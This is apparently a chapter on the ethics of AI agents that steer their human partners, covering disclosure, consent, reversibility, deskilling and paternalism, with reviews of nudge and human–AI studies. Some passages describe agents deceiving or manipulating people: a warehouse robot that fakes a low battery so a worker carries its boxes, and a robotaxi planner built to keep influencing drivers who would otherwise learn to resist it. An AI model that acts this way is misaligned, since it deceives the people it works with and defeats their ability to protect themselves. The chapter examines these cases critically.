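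An influence passes the *publicity test* if it would survive a full explanation to the people it affects. "Survive" could mean that the designer could still defend the influence, or that it would still work. Blocking a partner's way would still work after an explanation, but it would be hard to defend if the explanation revealed that her detours earn money for the agent's owner. Most people would probably accept the reason for the exaggerated lag, even if knowing it weakened the effect.

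Influencing how someone learns is morally acceptable if the designer could defend it. A surprise fire drill isn't wrong just because the staff can't be told the time in advance. But designers can easily imagine that others would agree with them, so they would learn more by explaining the method to some prospective users and asking whether they would accept it.

### Do people resist once they know?

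Bovens thought that nudges "work best in the dark". *Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested this by asking Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers to fill in a hypothetical form about end-of-life medical care. (The paper gives the number of participants as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another.) For five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube, the form already had an answer ticked. The ticked answers, assigned at random, favoured either prolonging life or avoiding discomfort. Some participants learned this before they filled in the form and others afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

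The table gives the average share who chose comfort over prolonging life.

| | Comfort already ticked | Prolonging life already ticked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, for those who learned afterwards | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The pre-ticked answers still influenced people who had been warned, but the effect was about two-fifths smaller. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that policymakers can disclose nudges with "little diminution" in their impact, which seems optimistic. After a warning, the effect was statistically significant when averaged across the five treatments, but for only one treatment on its own. The pre-ticked answers had no effect on people's overall goal for their care. More than three-quarters wanted comfort whatever the form suggested, so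 people with firm views may not need a warning.

In *Transparency and nudging*, Michaelsen (2024) singles out an experiment by Bruns and co-authors (2018) for its comparatively high stakes. Each of 498 students in Rotterdam and Hamburg received €10 and could give some of it to a fund that buys up carbon emission permits. Students who saw an empty box gave €1.82 on average. Those who saw a preselected €8 gave €2.95, and those who also read that this amount might influence them gave €3.04. Neither this warning nor an explanation of the purpose made a significant difference, but only about 40 students saw each version that explained the purpose. For the warning, the researchers calculated that they had a 79 percent chance of detecting a difference of about €1.15. That is roughly the whole effect of the preselected amount, so they could have missed a smaller drop in donations.

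In almost every experiment Michaelsen reviews, telling people about a nudge does not weaken its effect. In one exception, a notice reduced the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62 to 50 percent. Paunov and others pooled 19 studies and found no difference between open and hidden nudges, though only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or online panel.

One explanation is that many participants didn't take in the notices. In several studies that Michaelsen reviews, about half of the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about what they had read. People may also have complied to please the researchers, who were often asking for a favour such as answering extra questions.

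*Transparent by choice* reports that some notices about website defaults even increase compliance. An agent that chose the wording of its own notices could therefore learn to use disclosure as another way to steer its partner.

These results apply only partly to an agent that works with someone repeatedly. A preselected amount doesn't depend on anyone believing something false, but the rehabilitation display that understates a patient's force does. Telling her when the display does this could cancel the effect, while telling her only that it sometimes does might not. Suppose it shows four-fifths of her real force and she is aiming for 20 newtons, so she has to press with 25 to reach the mark. If she knows that the display is understating her force at that moment, and by how much, she can stop when it shows 16. She can't make that correction if she knows only that it sometimes understates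 her force.

A partner also has many more chances to learn how to resist. Drivers in a study by Sagheb and colleagues learned to get past an autonomous car within a dozen encounters on each road. An agent that doesn't disclose its influence may therefore lose it anyway, and disclosure might only make that happen sooner.

### When an opaque robot does better

Being open can also slow a team down. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) considers a person and a robot that earn the same reward. The person doesn't know whether the robot is "capable" or "confused" (able to do only part of the task). A *transparent* robot's actions reveal which it is. With an *opaque* robot, the person ends up with the same belief in either case.

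In one example, a person and a robot can go for a near block worth 1 point or a far block worth 2, but only a capable robot can help her get the far one. She thinks there is a one in five chance that her robot is capable, so if she commits to the far block without finding out, she can expect 0.4 points (0.2 × 2), compared with 1 for the near block. They start closer to the near block and have only five moves, so even a capable robot does best to go for the near block with her, and she never discovers what it can do.

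The researchers then had 13 people each build eight towers with a robot arm. A capable arm could lift large and small blocks, and a confused one could lift only small blocks. People scored higher with the opaque arm, even though they identified its type only 48 percent of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 75 percent for the transparent arm. Another 30 people shared control of a simulated car for three moves at a time, and they also did better with an opaque partner. Neither group clearly preferred one kind of robot.

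The tower scoring helped the opaque arm. A team gained half a point when both partners chose the same block and lost half a point when they didn't, while a taller block added only a tenth of a point. The opaque arm chose the same blocks whatever its type, which probably made it easier to match.

This is a weak argument for hiding steering. The robot hid only what it could lift, and it shared its partner's reward. In the simulations, opacity was the best policy less often when interactions lasted longer and people learned faster, which is also when an agent has most to gain from steering. The robot could also reveal its ability only through its actions. A label reading "lifts small blocks only" would have given people the same information without using up any moves.

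### Agreeing not to know when

People sometimes want an agent to steer them without telling them when. A trainee crane operator, for example, may want a simulator to produce faults at random, because real faults come without warning. She knows that the simulator adapts, what it is meant to teach her and how it does so, but she chooses not to know when the faults will come.

Bovens sees little to object to when people choose to be nudged. Someone who chooses a partner who likes to nudge, or goes to work for an openly paternalistic company, can hardly complain when the healthy food is at the front of the fridge. The people who built towers with the robot arm had agreed to something similar. They gave informed consent and knew they could leave, but nobody told them which version of the robot they were working with.

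However, the trainee may also be giving open-ended consent. If she can't tell when the simulator is intervening, she can't tell whether it is keeping to the agreement. She therefore needs limits that someone can check, such as which faults it may produce and how severe they may be, and a record that shows her each intervention afterwards.

The way a developer asks for consent also matters. In *When Not to Ask*, McGrew, Raskoff and Berkman (2022) defend letting medical researchers present one decision as the standard way forward, which obscures that participants have a choice, although they can easily opt out. This would be a poor way to get consent to steering. Loewenstein and colleagues found that a pre-ticked answer influences people even after a warning, so the box for "adaptive coaching" should start empty to avoid steering people into consenting.

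### Telling her afterwards

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues look to research on human subjects, among other fields, for ways to govern systems that influence people. Psychologists who mislead participants normally have to *debrief* them by explaining afterwards what they did and why.

Debriefing can correct a false belief without removing its effects. In the experiment with the medical forms, people who learned about the ticked answers afterwards could choose again, but their answers still differed by 11 points depending on which form they had seen first. Debriefing can also damage trust. Michaelsen reports that in some experiments, people who learned about a default only after choosing thought worse of whoever had set it. This loss of trust matters more in rehabilitation than in a psychology experiment, because a patient who learns that the display misled her may have to keep using it.

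### When to ask again

When a person first agrees to work with an agent, the agent has almost no information about her. Five months later, it may have learned that she gives up after two failures in a row and agrees to almost anything at the end of a shift. This information didn't exist when she consented, so she couldn't have considered how the agent might use it.

Asking for her consent only once a year could leave such changes unmentioned for months. It would be better to ask again whenever the agent takes on a new aim, adopts a new method, starts using a new kind of information about her, or changes her more than anyone expected. Someone other than the agent should ask, since an agent that benefits from her consent could learn to ask at the end of a shift, when she is tired.

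The human partner also needs to be able to withdraw. If she can only stop a robot arm from training her by no longer using it, she will probably put up with the training, even if it has been disclosed to her. De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a nudge can be resistible without being transparent. For example, a student can take the cake without knowing why the salad came first. An influence can also be obvious and still hard to resist, as when an agent stands between a cook and the onions.

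### An employee, a child, a patient and a driver

An employee can understand a notice about the robot her company has assigned her but may not feel free to refuse it. Suppose a robot arm shortens the wait between parts by half a percent every working day. She would probably never notice the change from one day to the next, but after 100 days a 20-second wait would have fallen to about 12 seconds. Her signature on a form would do little to justify this, because she might have lost her job if she had refused to sign. A company can reasonably require some training, such as emergency drills, without her consent, but it then has to justify the training in some other way. It should also tell her both the daily change and the total. If the robot steers her beyond what the job requires, she should be able to refuse without her manager finding out.

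When an AI agent tutors a child, a parent has to give consent. That consent can cover steering that is good for the child, such as giving her an easier problem after two failures, but not tricks that keep her using the app for the company's benefit. An eight-year-old can still understand that the program picks easier questions when she is stuck, and if she hates this, her objection should count. She can't be expected to watch for manipulation herself, so her parent or teacher should be able to see what the tutor has been doing.

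Advance consent suits the rehabilitation patient best. She and her therapist want the same thing, and she can know everything about the method except when it will be used. The therapist can tell her that the display will sometimes understate her force by up to a fifth, and show her the true figures at the end of each session. She may be holding back because the exercise hurts, so the therapist should also limit her real force and let her stop whenever she likes. If patients who have agreed to the method press as hard as patients who don't know about it, there is no reason to keep it secret.

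A driver who meets an automated car hasn't agreed to let it influence her. Nobody can ask for her consent in the middle of a merge, and a sign on the car could at most disclose the type of influence. A city that licenses robotaxis doesn't consent for her either. Bovens discusses a similar problem, in which a majority elects a government that promises to nudge people and a minority objects. He thinks each nudge must then be detectable, so that the minority can protect themselves. Schmidt describes critics who worry that inconspicuous nudges are hard to control, whether individually or democratically.

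A robotaxi fleet could create this problem if it learned which local drivers give way and merged in front of them more often. Each merge would look ordinary, and only the company's data would show the pattern. Since the operator can't rely on consent, it has to meet the no-loss standard or show that other drivers have no claim to what they lose. It also shouldn't build profiles of individual drivers, because they can't object to records they don't know about.

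### What a partner needs to know

Even a well-informed partner can't authorise everything. The trainee can agree to random faults in a simulator, but not in a real crane with people walking underneath. Consent also doesn't cover methods that nobody told her about, and if the agent steered her into agreeing, her agreement can't justify more steering. Consent doesn't make false feedback true either, so a patient who agreed to the distorted display still needs to see the real figures.

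For the arm that exaggerates its lag, a minimal notice could be quite short:

> This arm keeps track of how you learn. During the first few sessions, it will sometimes exaggerate how far it drifts, so that you learn to correct for it sooner. We won't tell you when. After each session, you can see which movements it changed. You can turn this off at any time and keep using the arm.

The notice leaves out the timing but offers a record instead. If the arm also served someone else's interests, for example because her employer had chosen the settings to increase output, the notice would have to say so.

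Many people misunderstood the notices in the nudge experiments, so the developer should check whether she has understood this one. He could ask her how much of a 4 cm drift during the first session was caused by the arm itself, to which the correct answer is that she can't tell yet.

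## Whether the change can be undone

Turning off the arm's exaggeration stops the arm from steering its operator any further, but she keeps what she has already learned. If she now expects more drift than the arm really has, withdrawing her consent won't correct that expectation.

A change is *reversible* if the person can get back to roughly how she was before in that respect. Some changes *fade* once the steering stops, and others last until she decides to *undo* them. A jingle stuck in someone's head will be gone in a few days, even if she can't get rid of it by trying. The mechanic's false belief that the bracket must go on first could last for years, yet she could get rid of it in five minutes by trying the other order. Some changes also take much more effort to undo than others.

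| What changed | If nobody does anything | How she could undo it | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: the bracket must go on first | probably lasts | look at evidence against it | little, once she has a reason to look |
| Motor habit: steering right because an arm drifts left | fades as she uses ordinary arms | practise with an ordinary arm | some clumsy movements |
| Skill: parking without help, which she has lost through disuse | gets worse | practise again | time, and perhaps a dented car |
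| Shared convention: drivers give way to robotaxis | lasts while most drivers follow it | get other drivers to change too | a risk of collision if she changes alone |
| Preference: liking Bach better than film songs | may drift | play and listen to other things | perhaps very little, but she has to want to |

Being able to undo a change protects someone least when the change is to her preferences, because she may no longer want to undo it. The woman at the piano could probably recover her old taste with effort, but she likes Bach now and has no reason to try. The same would be true if an app had given her that taste by a method she would have objected to.

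### Learning to read

There is a good case for treating reversibility as a mark of legitimate steering. If the partner can undo a change, the final decision is still hers. Keeping the change when she could easily drop it is some evidence that she accepts it.

Learning to read is a problem for this view. A literate adult can't look at a stop sign and see only shapes, however hard she tries, but nobody thinks this counts against teaching children to read. Reading lessons wouldn't be easier to defend if their effects wore off after a year, since they are meant to cause a lasting change.

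A manipulation can also be wrong even if it is brief. Suppose a warehouse robot pretends that its battery is low so that a worker will carry its boxes for an afternoon. That evening she sees that the battery is full, and the next day she leaves the boxes to the robot again. Her false belief lasted a few hours and she corrected it easily, but the robot still tricked her into doing its work.

The manipulation wasn't fully reversible, because she didn't get the afternoon back. But by that standard almost nothing is reversible, since every change takes up some of a person's time. She could also still object to the trick if her employer paid her double for the afternoon and she lost nothing on balance, so her complaint isn't about the lost time.

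### Insurance against a wrong guess

Reversibility makes more sense as a way to limit the damage when someone wrongly judges that a change will benefit a person. Suppose a developer wants an agent to change a worker's routine. If he is right, she will be better off by 1 point a week for 50 weeks. If he is wrong, she will be worse off by 3 points a week. When she can't undo the change, she can expect to gain only if the chance that he is right is above 75 percent.

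Suppose that she would notice a bad routine after five weeks, and that the effort of getting rid of it would take away 5 points. She then loses 20 points from a mistake instead of 150, and the threshold falls to about 29 percent. If the developer were 99 percent sure, as we might be about reading, being able to undo the change would hardly matter, because her expected gain would be 49.3 points with that option and 48 without it.

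This accounts for reading, and it also shows why reversibility alone can't make steering legitimate. A developer who is 30 percent sure passes the lower threshold, but he should expect to make seven workers in ten worse off for five weeks. The calculation also leaves out whether the agent deceived any of them, and it assumes that a worker notices in the fifth week that something is wrong. If she never notices, she loses the full 150 points, even if she could easily have gone back.

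### Doctors who get used to a second pair of eyes

Some of the best evidence on which skills people keep when an AI system is gone comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Computer-aided detection marks suspected polyps on the screen. The worry is that a doctor who uses it may come to find fewer polyps without it than she did before she started using it. If she only finds more with it than without it, that isn't a worrying kind of dependence, just as it isn't worrying that a driver sees better with glasses.

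*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found only one study that tested this directly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists did without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. If AI caused the whole drop, it reduced the number of patients with a detected adenoma by about 60 per thousand.

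AI use may not have caused the whole drop. The study didn't randomly assign doctors or centres, and the patients, the season or something else could have differed between the two periods. The doctors were also still using AI for other examinations, so the study shows how they did when they worked without it, but not how much of the drop would have remained if the centres had removed it.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers expected AI to raise detection and the gain to last. The table shows how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

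| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, their odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were almost the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03, 95 percent confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). At 36.3 percent, their unadjusted rate still showed more than half of the gain, largely because three of the seven doctors, all with below-average rates at the start, did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The experienced doctors showed no significant change.

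The trial is fairly good evidence against a large lasting loss. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI was introduced were 0.69 times the odds before. For the experienced Norwegians, the corresponding figure after AI was removed was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The trial could have missed a smaller loss, and the two studies measured different things, since the Norwegian doctors judged the size of polyps by eye and didn't need a laboratory to confirm what they were. The less experienced doctors also had well over a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Results for individual doctors are too noisy to help much. Pedersen and colleagues count one doctor as having lost skill after finding polyps in 3 of 17 patients at the end, but finding them in one more patient would have reversed that verdict.

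Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may disappear some time after AI is removed. Both sets of results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if AI never caused a loss. To tell which is right, researchers would have to test doctors without the AI twice, first while they still use it for other examinations and again after it has been removed altogether. A hospital that has no plans to remove its AI should care more about the first test, because it shows what will happen when the system breaks down.

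### Keeping an AI's mistakes

People can also pick up errors from an AI system. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) showed volunteers squares filled with dark and light cells and asked them to diagnose a made-up disease based on which colour was more common. Some volunteers also saw a label above each square with a recommendation from a supposed AI. The recommendations were right for most squares but always wrong for one type, those with 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light.

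In one experiment, 100 people classified 60 squares with the AI and 99 did so alone. Everyone then classified 25 more without help. On the first 60, the group working with the AI misclassified 35 percent of the critical squares, compared with 6 percent for those working alone. On the last 25, that group still misclassified 18 percent of the critical squares, compared with 5 percent for the others. The people who had worked with the AI also leaned towards its mistaken answer on squares that were exactly half dark and half light, which it had never labelled.

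In a further experiment, the error rate hardly fell after the AI was removed. People who started with the AI got 37 percent of the critical squares wrong with it and 33 percent wrong over the next 40 squares without it. Practising alone first didn't protect another group, who made few errors on their own but got 37 percent wrong as soon as they had the AI.

Anyone could have undone this change by looking at the squares more carefully, since the rule was simple and people who had never used the AI rarely broke it. In the further experiment, about four in five participants even said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations. So the worker who is supposed to notice a bad routine in week five may see that the agent is sometimes wrong and still not realize that she now makes the same mistakes.

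Vicente and Matute write that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", but they tested people in the same session as the recommendations, so the errors may have disappeared by the next day. The disease and the AI were fictitious, and the volunteers had no experience of the task. An experienced radiologist might be harder to mislead, or quicker to recover.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, later tried to prevent the problem by telling half the participants in one experiment beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. After the AI was gone, the warned participants misclassified 13 to 14 percent of the critical squares, depending on the direction of the AI's error, while the others misclassified 24 to 31 percent. In another experiment, warned participants still made more errors than people who had worked without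 AI throughout. The warning also did not significantly change how people judged the evenly split squares. The warning came before the task and prevented some of the change, so we don't know whether a warning afterwards would have undone any of it.

Glickman and Sharot (2024) found in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* that people's own judgements gradually move towards an AI's. In one experiment, participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder and half were happier, but the AI called about 65 percent of them sad. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 49.9 percent before they saw the AI's answers to 61.4 percent in the last block of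 trials with it.

Participants gave these first answers before seeing the AI's answer for that set of faces, so they weren't simply copying it. But they always saw its answer seconds later, and we can't tell from the experiment how long the bias would have lasted without that reinforcement. Glickman and Sharot also report that people's judgements improve when the AI is accurate, so whether we want the effect to last depends on what the AI has taught them.

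### Drivers who learn their way out

Sometimes people escape an agent's influence while the agent is still present. In a study by Sagheb and colleagues, drivers learned within a dozen encounters on each road to ignore an autonomous car or get past it. The car's influence had faded, but the drivers hadn't gone back to how they were before, and the researchers didn't test whether they would now treat other cars the same way. If they did, the car would have had an unintended effect that outlasted its influence, a more aggressive style of driving.

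Sagheb and colleagues treat the fading as a fault to repair. Their remedy is a planner that, unlike the original one, expects drivers' reactions to change. It keeps a range of guesses about how a driver currently responds and how the car's behaviour will alter those responses later, updates the guesses as it watches her, and chooses actions that will keep its influence going. (The drone that kept people guessing used a simplified version.)

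In one of their simulations, for example, the driver became assertive if the car had merged in front of her in more than three of the last six encounters, and became cautious again after a crash. A car whose planner accounted for this rule could cut in every other time indefinitely without making her assertive. Over 100 encounters, the new planner slowed her down more than the old one did, with fewer collisions.

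The researchers then had 20 people drive with three cars: one with the old planner, one with the old planner plus random variation in its movements, and one with the new planner. Each person met each car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. All three cars influenced people at the start, but only the one with the new planner still did at the end. People found that car harder to predict than the other two and felt they had to change their own driving more. It had fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection, but no fewer than the randomly varying car on the highway.

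Sixty encounters in a simulator are far fewer than a driver has in years of commuting, and with more time drivers might have worked out the new planner too. Still, the remedy works by making it harder for a driver to learn how to escape the car's influence. If that influence is bad for her, she loses the protection her own learning would normally give her. A developer who wants to use such a planner therefore needs to be much surer that the influence is good for the people it affects, for much the same reason that the threshold in the worker's case was 75 percent instead of 29.

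### Taking the agent away

A developer can find out what an agent leaves behind by measuring the same people several times.

1. Before they meet the agent, measure how they do alone and with a partner that doesn't steer them.
2. While they are working with the agent, switch off its steering on a few occasions without announcing which. Patton and colleagues did something similar when they removed the extra distortion on one movement in eight.
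3. Remove the agent and measure them again at once, then again some weeks later.
4. Measure them with a different partner, ideally one that behaves differently from the agent.

Another group should go through the same steps with an agent that doesn't steer. Without that group, a developer can't separate the agent's effect from the effect of ordinary practice. Both colonoscopy studies have this weakness, among others.

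The different partner matters because a person may have learned a habit specific to one agent or a more general one. For example, a driver may have learned to accelerate whenever one company's robotaxis signal. Removing those cars solves the problem only if she hasn't started doing the same to others, such as buses and cyclists. In the study with three cars, each person drove with all of them in turn, so the data might show whether habits from one car carried over to the next. The published results compare the cars but don't cover this.

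| Just after removal | Weeks later | With a different partner | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| as before | as before | as before | she was only responding to what the agent did |
| changed | as before | as before | the change fades by itself |
| changed | changed | as before | she learned something about this agent or its setting |
| changed | changed | changed | she has a general skill, belief, habit or taste |

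These measurements show whether a change lasts, but not whether she can undo it. To test that, the developer should tell her what the agent did, ask her to go back to her old way, and record how long it takes and how hard she finds it. An operator who needs ten movements to stop overcorrecting for a drift has lost very little. If she still overcorrects after a week of trying, the developer has good reason to stop using the method until he knows why.

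If the agent has changed her taste, she may not want to go back, and it would be strange to ask her to try. The developer can still ask whether she would choose the method again now that she knows about it, but her answer may partly reflect the taste the agent gave her.

Removing an agent can also put other people at risk. If a doctor has lost some of her skill, her patients will get worse care while the hospital measures the loss. The hospital could instead test her on recorded colonoscopies in which other doctors have already found the polyps.

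## Steering people toward safer or healthier behaviour

People can't always undo their own mistakes, let alone an agent's. A patient who gets up too soon after a hip operation may fall and never walk well again. An agent that steers her away from that risk is acting for her good, but it may be going against her wishes.

### What makes an act paternalistic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* sets out three conditions. Someone acts paternalistically towards a person if

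1. what they do interferes with her liberty or autonomy,
2. they do it without her consent, and
3. they do it only because they believe it will improve her welfare, or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

Interference includes force, lying, and withholding information that the person has a right to. The rehabilitation display that secretly understates how hard a patient is pressing can therefore be paternalistic, even though she can stop whenever she likes. The second condition doesn't require the person to object, because she may not know what is happening. The third condition is narrow, so a health coach that an insurer builds to reduce its claims isn't paternalistic, even if every message it sends is about the user's health. This doesn't excuse the coach, because most people would prefer one that meddled for their own sake.

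One disagreement about paternalism is whether interference can be justified when a person is choosing freely. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) defines *soft* paternalism as the view that interference can be justified only when her action isn't substantially voluntary. *Hard* paternalism sometimes allows interference even when she knows what she is doing and means to do it.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill gave the standard example of someone about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. A bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if harm is only possible, not certain, he alone can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Others should warn him and let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

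Paternalists also disagree about whether it is acceptable to interfere only with a person's means or also with her ends. Suppose the hip patient wants to go home, knows that her exercises would get her there sooner, and skips them because they are boring. A *weak* paternalist would allow a robot to press her, since she is defeating her own goal. If she would rather stay on the ward because she likes the company, only a *strong* paternalist would allow the robot to press her, because it would be replacing her goal with another. A soft paternalist would leave her alone in both cases if her choice is fully voluntary.

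Mill's example of seizing a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge, when there is no time to warn him, is an imperfect model for an agent. A robot beside a hospital bed can only estimate whether a patient will fall. If it stops her from walking whenever the true chance of a fall is one in five, four out of five of the walks it prevents would have gone fine. A robot that can talk will also usually have time to warn her. And unlike Mill's bystander, who meets the man once, the robot sees the patient every morning. If it always stops her, she may never learn to judge her own balance, which she will need to do at home.

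### Better off by whose judgement?

In 2003, the economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed *libertarian paternalism*. They wanted institutions to nudge people towards what is best for them. For example, an employer can enrol staff in a pension plan by default and let them opt out. The approach is libertarian because nobody loses an option, and paternalistic because it aims to make people better off *as judged by themselves*. It is meant to help them reach goals they already have.

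By the three conditions above, much of this isn't paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a warning on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with a smoker's liberty, and suggests that "benevolence" would describe the approach as well. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, replies to critics who think nudges threaten human agency that people fully retain their agency because nudges don't compromise their freedom of choice.

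A harder problem is that the designer of a nudge has to guess what people would judge to be better. The designer may assume that someone prefers good health to sugary drinks when she doesn't. In *Boosting*, Herzog and Hertwig (2024) consider nudging questionable when people's goals are uncertain, differ widely or conflict with one another. All three are common in matters of health.

An agent that works with one person has an advantage over a government because it can ask what that person wants. But the answer may not match what the person does. Suppose a woman tells her coaching app that she wants to run four times a week, and then runs once. She may lack willpower and want help, or she may have said four because it sounded right, when she prefers to spend her evenings with her children. If the app assumes she lacks willpower, it will treat every missed run as a reason to push harder. It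 would do better to show her the record and ask whether she still wants the goal. It should ask early, before the coaching has changed her judgement.

### Nudges and boosts

A *boost* improves a person's own competence to decide or act. Herzog and Hertwig give the example of a doctor whose patient has symptoms that might indicate sepsis. Ten percent of patients at the clinic have sepsis. The symptoms appear in 80 percent of those who have it and 10 percent of those who don't. Many people find it hard to combine these percentages, but it becomes easy if they picture 100 patients. Ten have sepsis, and eight of those have the symptoms. Nine of the other 90 also have the symptoms. So 8 of the 17 patients with symptoms have sepsis, or 47 percent.

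Giving the doctor these counts is a short-term boost that helps with this patient, while teaching her to convert percentages into counts is a long-term boost that she can use with any patient. The table adapts Herzog and Hertwig's comparison by leaving out nudges that mainly inform people and adding an example.

| | Nudge | Long-term boost |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | behaviour | knowledge or skill |
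| Does she have to notice it? | no | yes, and she has to cooperate |
| Once it stops | behaviour goes back to what it was | the effect should last |
| Example | a coach books a walk for Tuesday unless she cancels | a coach teaches her to fit walks into a busy week |

The third row is too simple. Loewenstein and colleagues gave people medical forms with answers already ticked, and those answers still influenced people when they filled in a second form with nothing ticked. A nudge can also teach something its designer didn't intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that good defaults may reinforce people's habit of accepting whatever they are given. A woman who has benefited from her coach's defaults for a year may accept the next one without looking at it, even if it is an expensive subscription.

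Long-term boosts come closer to teaching, because the learner can question the method and decide whether to use what she has learned. She may therefore make a choice her doctor would not have wanted. Bovens objected that an infographic about the benefits of breast cancer screening might lead fewer women to attend. In *A reply to Luc Bovens*, Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) answer that the infographic was incomplete because it left out false alarms, and that women need complete information to weigh the benefits against the harms. This seems right, but Bovens's worry remains, since a fully informed woman might still decide not to attend. If developers reward an agent for attendance, it will have an incentive to nudge her instead of informing her.

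Nudges may also work less well than their reputation suggests. Herzog and Hertwig cite one meta-analysis that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Another found no sign of this bias in research on defaults, so the doubts don't apply equally to every kind of nudge.

### Can a default be a reason?

*Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (Levy, 2019) argues that most nudges give people reasons, often in the form of an implicit recommendation, whereas both sides of the debate usually assume that nudges bypass reasoning. In one study Levy discusses, 54 percent of lung specialists ordered a scan for a patient described to them. When the description said that a scan had already been ordered but not yet done, 71 percent let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to bias, but Levy replies that it is rational to treat another doctor's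 decision as evidence that the patient needs a scan.

Grundmann (2021), in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, accepts that defaults work partly as recommendations but doubts that this explains their whole effect. In a thought experiment, he predicts that customers who knew a supermarket had stocked its shelves at random would still slightly prefer products at eye level, because they are easier to reach. He also argues that defaults are too powerful to be mere advice. Politicians and doctors have long urged people to become organ donors, yet donor rates still depend heavily on whether people have to opt in or opt out. Grundmann calls his conclusion tentative.

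A coaching app could run a version of this test by setting everyone's daily walk to 30 minutes by default and telling half the users that a computer picked the number at random. If Levy is right, that half should change the setting more often, because they no longer have reason to take it as a recommendation. If both halves keep it equally often, they probably aren't treating it as advice.

Even if Levy is right, the recommendation may be bad. He accepts that a bad default undermines people's autonomy by giving them bad reasons. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2023) similarly argues that a nudged person can reason well, and that designers can rely on this to lead her towards their own ends. If an app's default is the plan that keeps people subscribed for longest, a user who sensibly takes it as expert advice has been misled. Scheffler's condition for teaching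 also requires that she can question the reasons she gets. An agent that talks, unlike a cafeteria shelf, can answer her by explaining why it chose 30 minutes.

### A car that knows the speed limit

*Intelligent speed assistance* reads the speed limit from road signs or a digital map and alerts a driver who exceeds it. The alert may be a light, a sound or an accelerator pedal that pushes back against her foot. The European Union has required the system in new cars since July 2024. The rules require that the driver be able to go faster than the system suggests and to switch it off, but it comes back on every time she starts the car.

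Mill would have little trouble with the alert, since it only warns her. He would also allow more than a warning, because speeding endangers other people as well as the driver, which is also why the requirement isn't purely paternalistic. The case for a stronger system, such as one she couldn't override, would have to rest mainly on protecting pedestrians and cyclists. It would also have to allow for mistakes, because a car that misread a sign could hold her at 30 on a motorway.

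Road engineers sometimes slow drivers down before a sharp bend by painting lane lines closer together, which gives drivers the illusion that they are going faster than they are. Both this older method and a chime leave the driver free to speed, but the chime compares well because it gives her accurate information that she can check against the next sign.

A chime that sounds every time a driver enters a new speed limit too fast can help her keep to the limit, but it could also leave her a worse driver without it. She may stop looking for signs and wait for the sound, and then miss the limit when she drives an older car that has no chime. A designer who wanted the system to teach her could delay the chime for a few seconds, so that she had a chance to notice the sign first, or list the limits she had missed at the end of the trip.

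The automatic restart is a default that takes only a moment to reject, but a driver who makes 500 trips a year, has thought about the system and doesn't want it has to reject it 500 times. That burden is easier to justify for a system that discourages speeding, which puts other people at risk, than for one that keeps suggesting she drink less coffee.

### Coaching someone to exercise

The same technique can be a nudge or a boost, depending on who controls it. Some people find it easier to exercise if they save their audiobooks for workouts. A coaching agent could lock a woman's audiobook until her phone detects that she is walking. This might get her walking, but perhaps only while she has the agent. Or the agent could explain the technique and help her set it up herself, which Herzog and Hertwig would count as a boost. She could then use it for other tasks, such as ironing.

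*Self-nudging*, in which people rearrange their own choices, falls between these. Herzog and Hertwig describe an app called one sec, which makes users wait a few seconds before opening any app they have chosen to use less. After six weeks, users opened those apps 57 percent less often and were more satisfied with their use of social media. They were still using one sec, so the result doesn't show that they had learned to do without it. But they had chosen both the goal and the obstacle, so nobody else had to guess what they wanted.

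A coach can also ask for a commitment before it sets a default. In an experiment with a hypothetical food delivery service, Banerjee and co-authors (2023) asked some people whether they would pledge to eat more sustainably, then showed them an order with the greenest option already selected. According to Herzog and Hertwig, this raised people's intention to choose sustainable food more than an ordinary default or a label did. The experiment measured intentions about imaginary meals, but a coach could easily use the same order by asking her on Sunday what she wants to manage that week and only then booking the walks.

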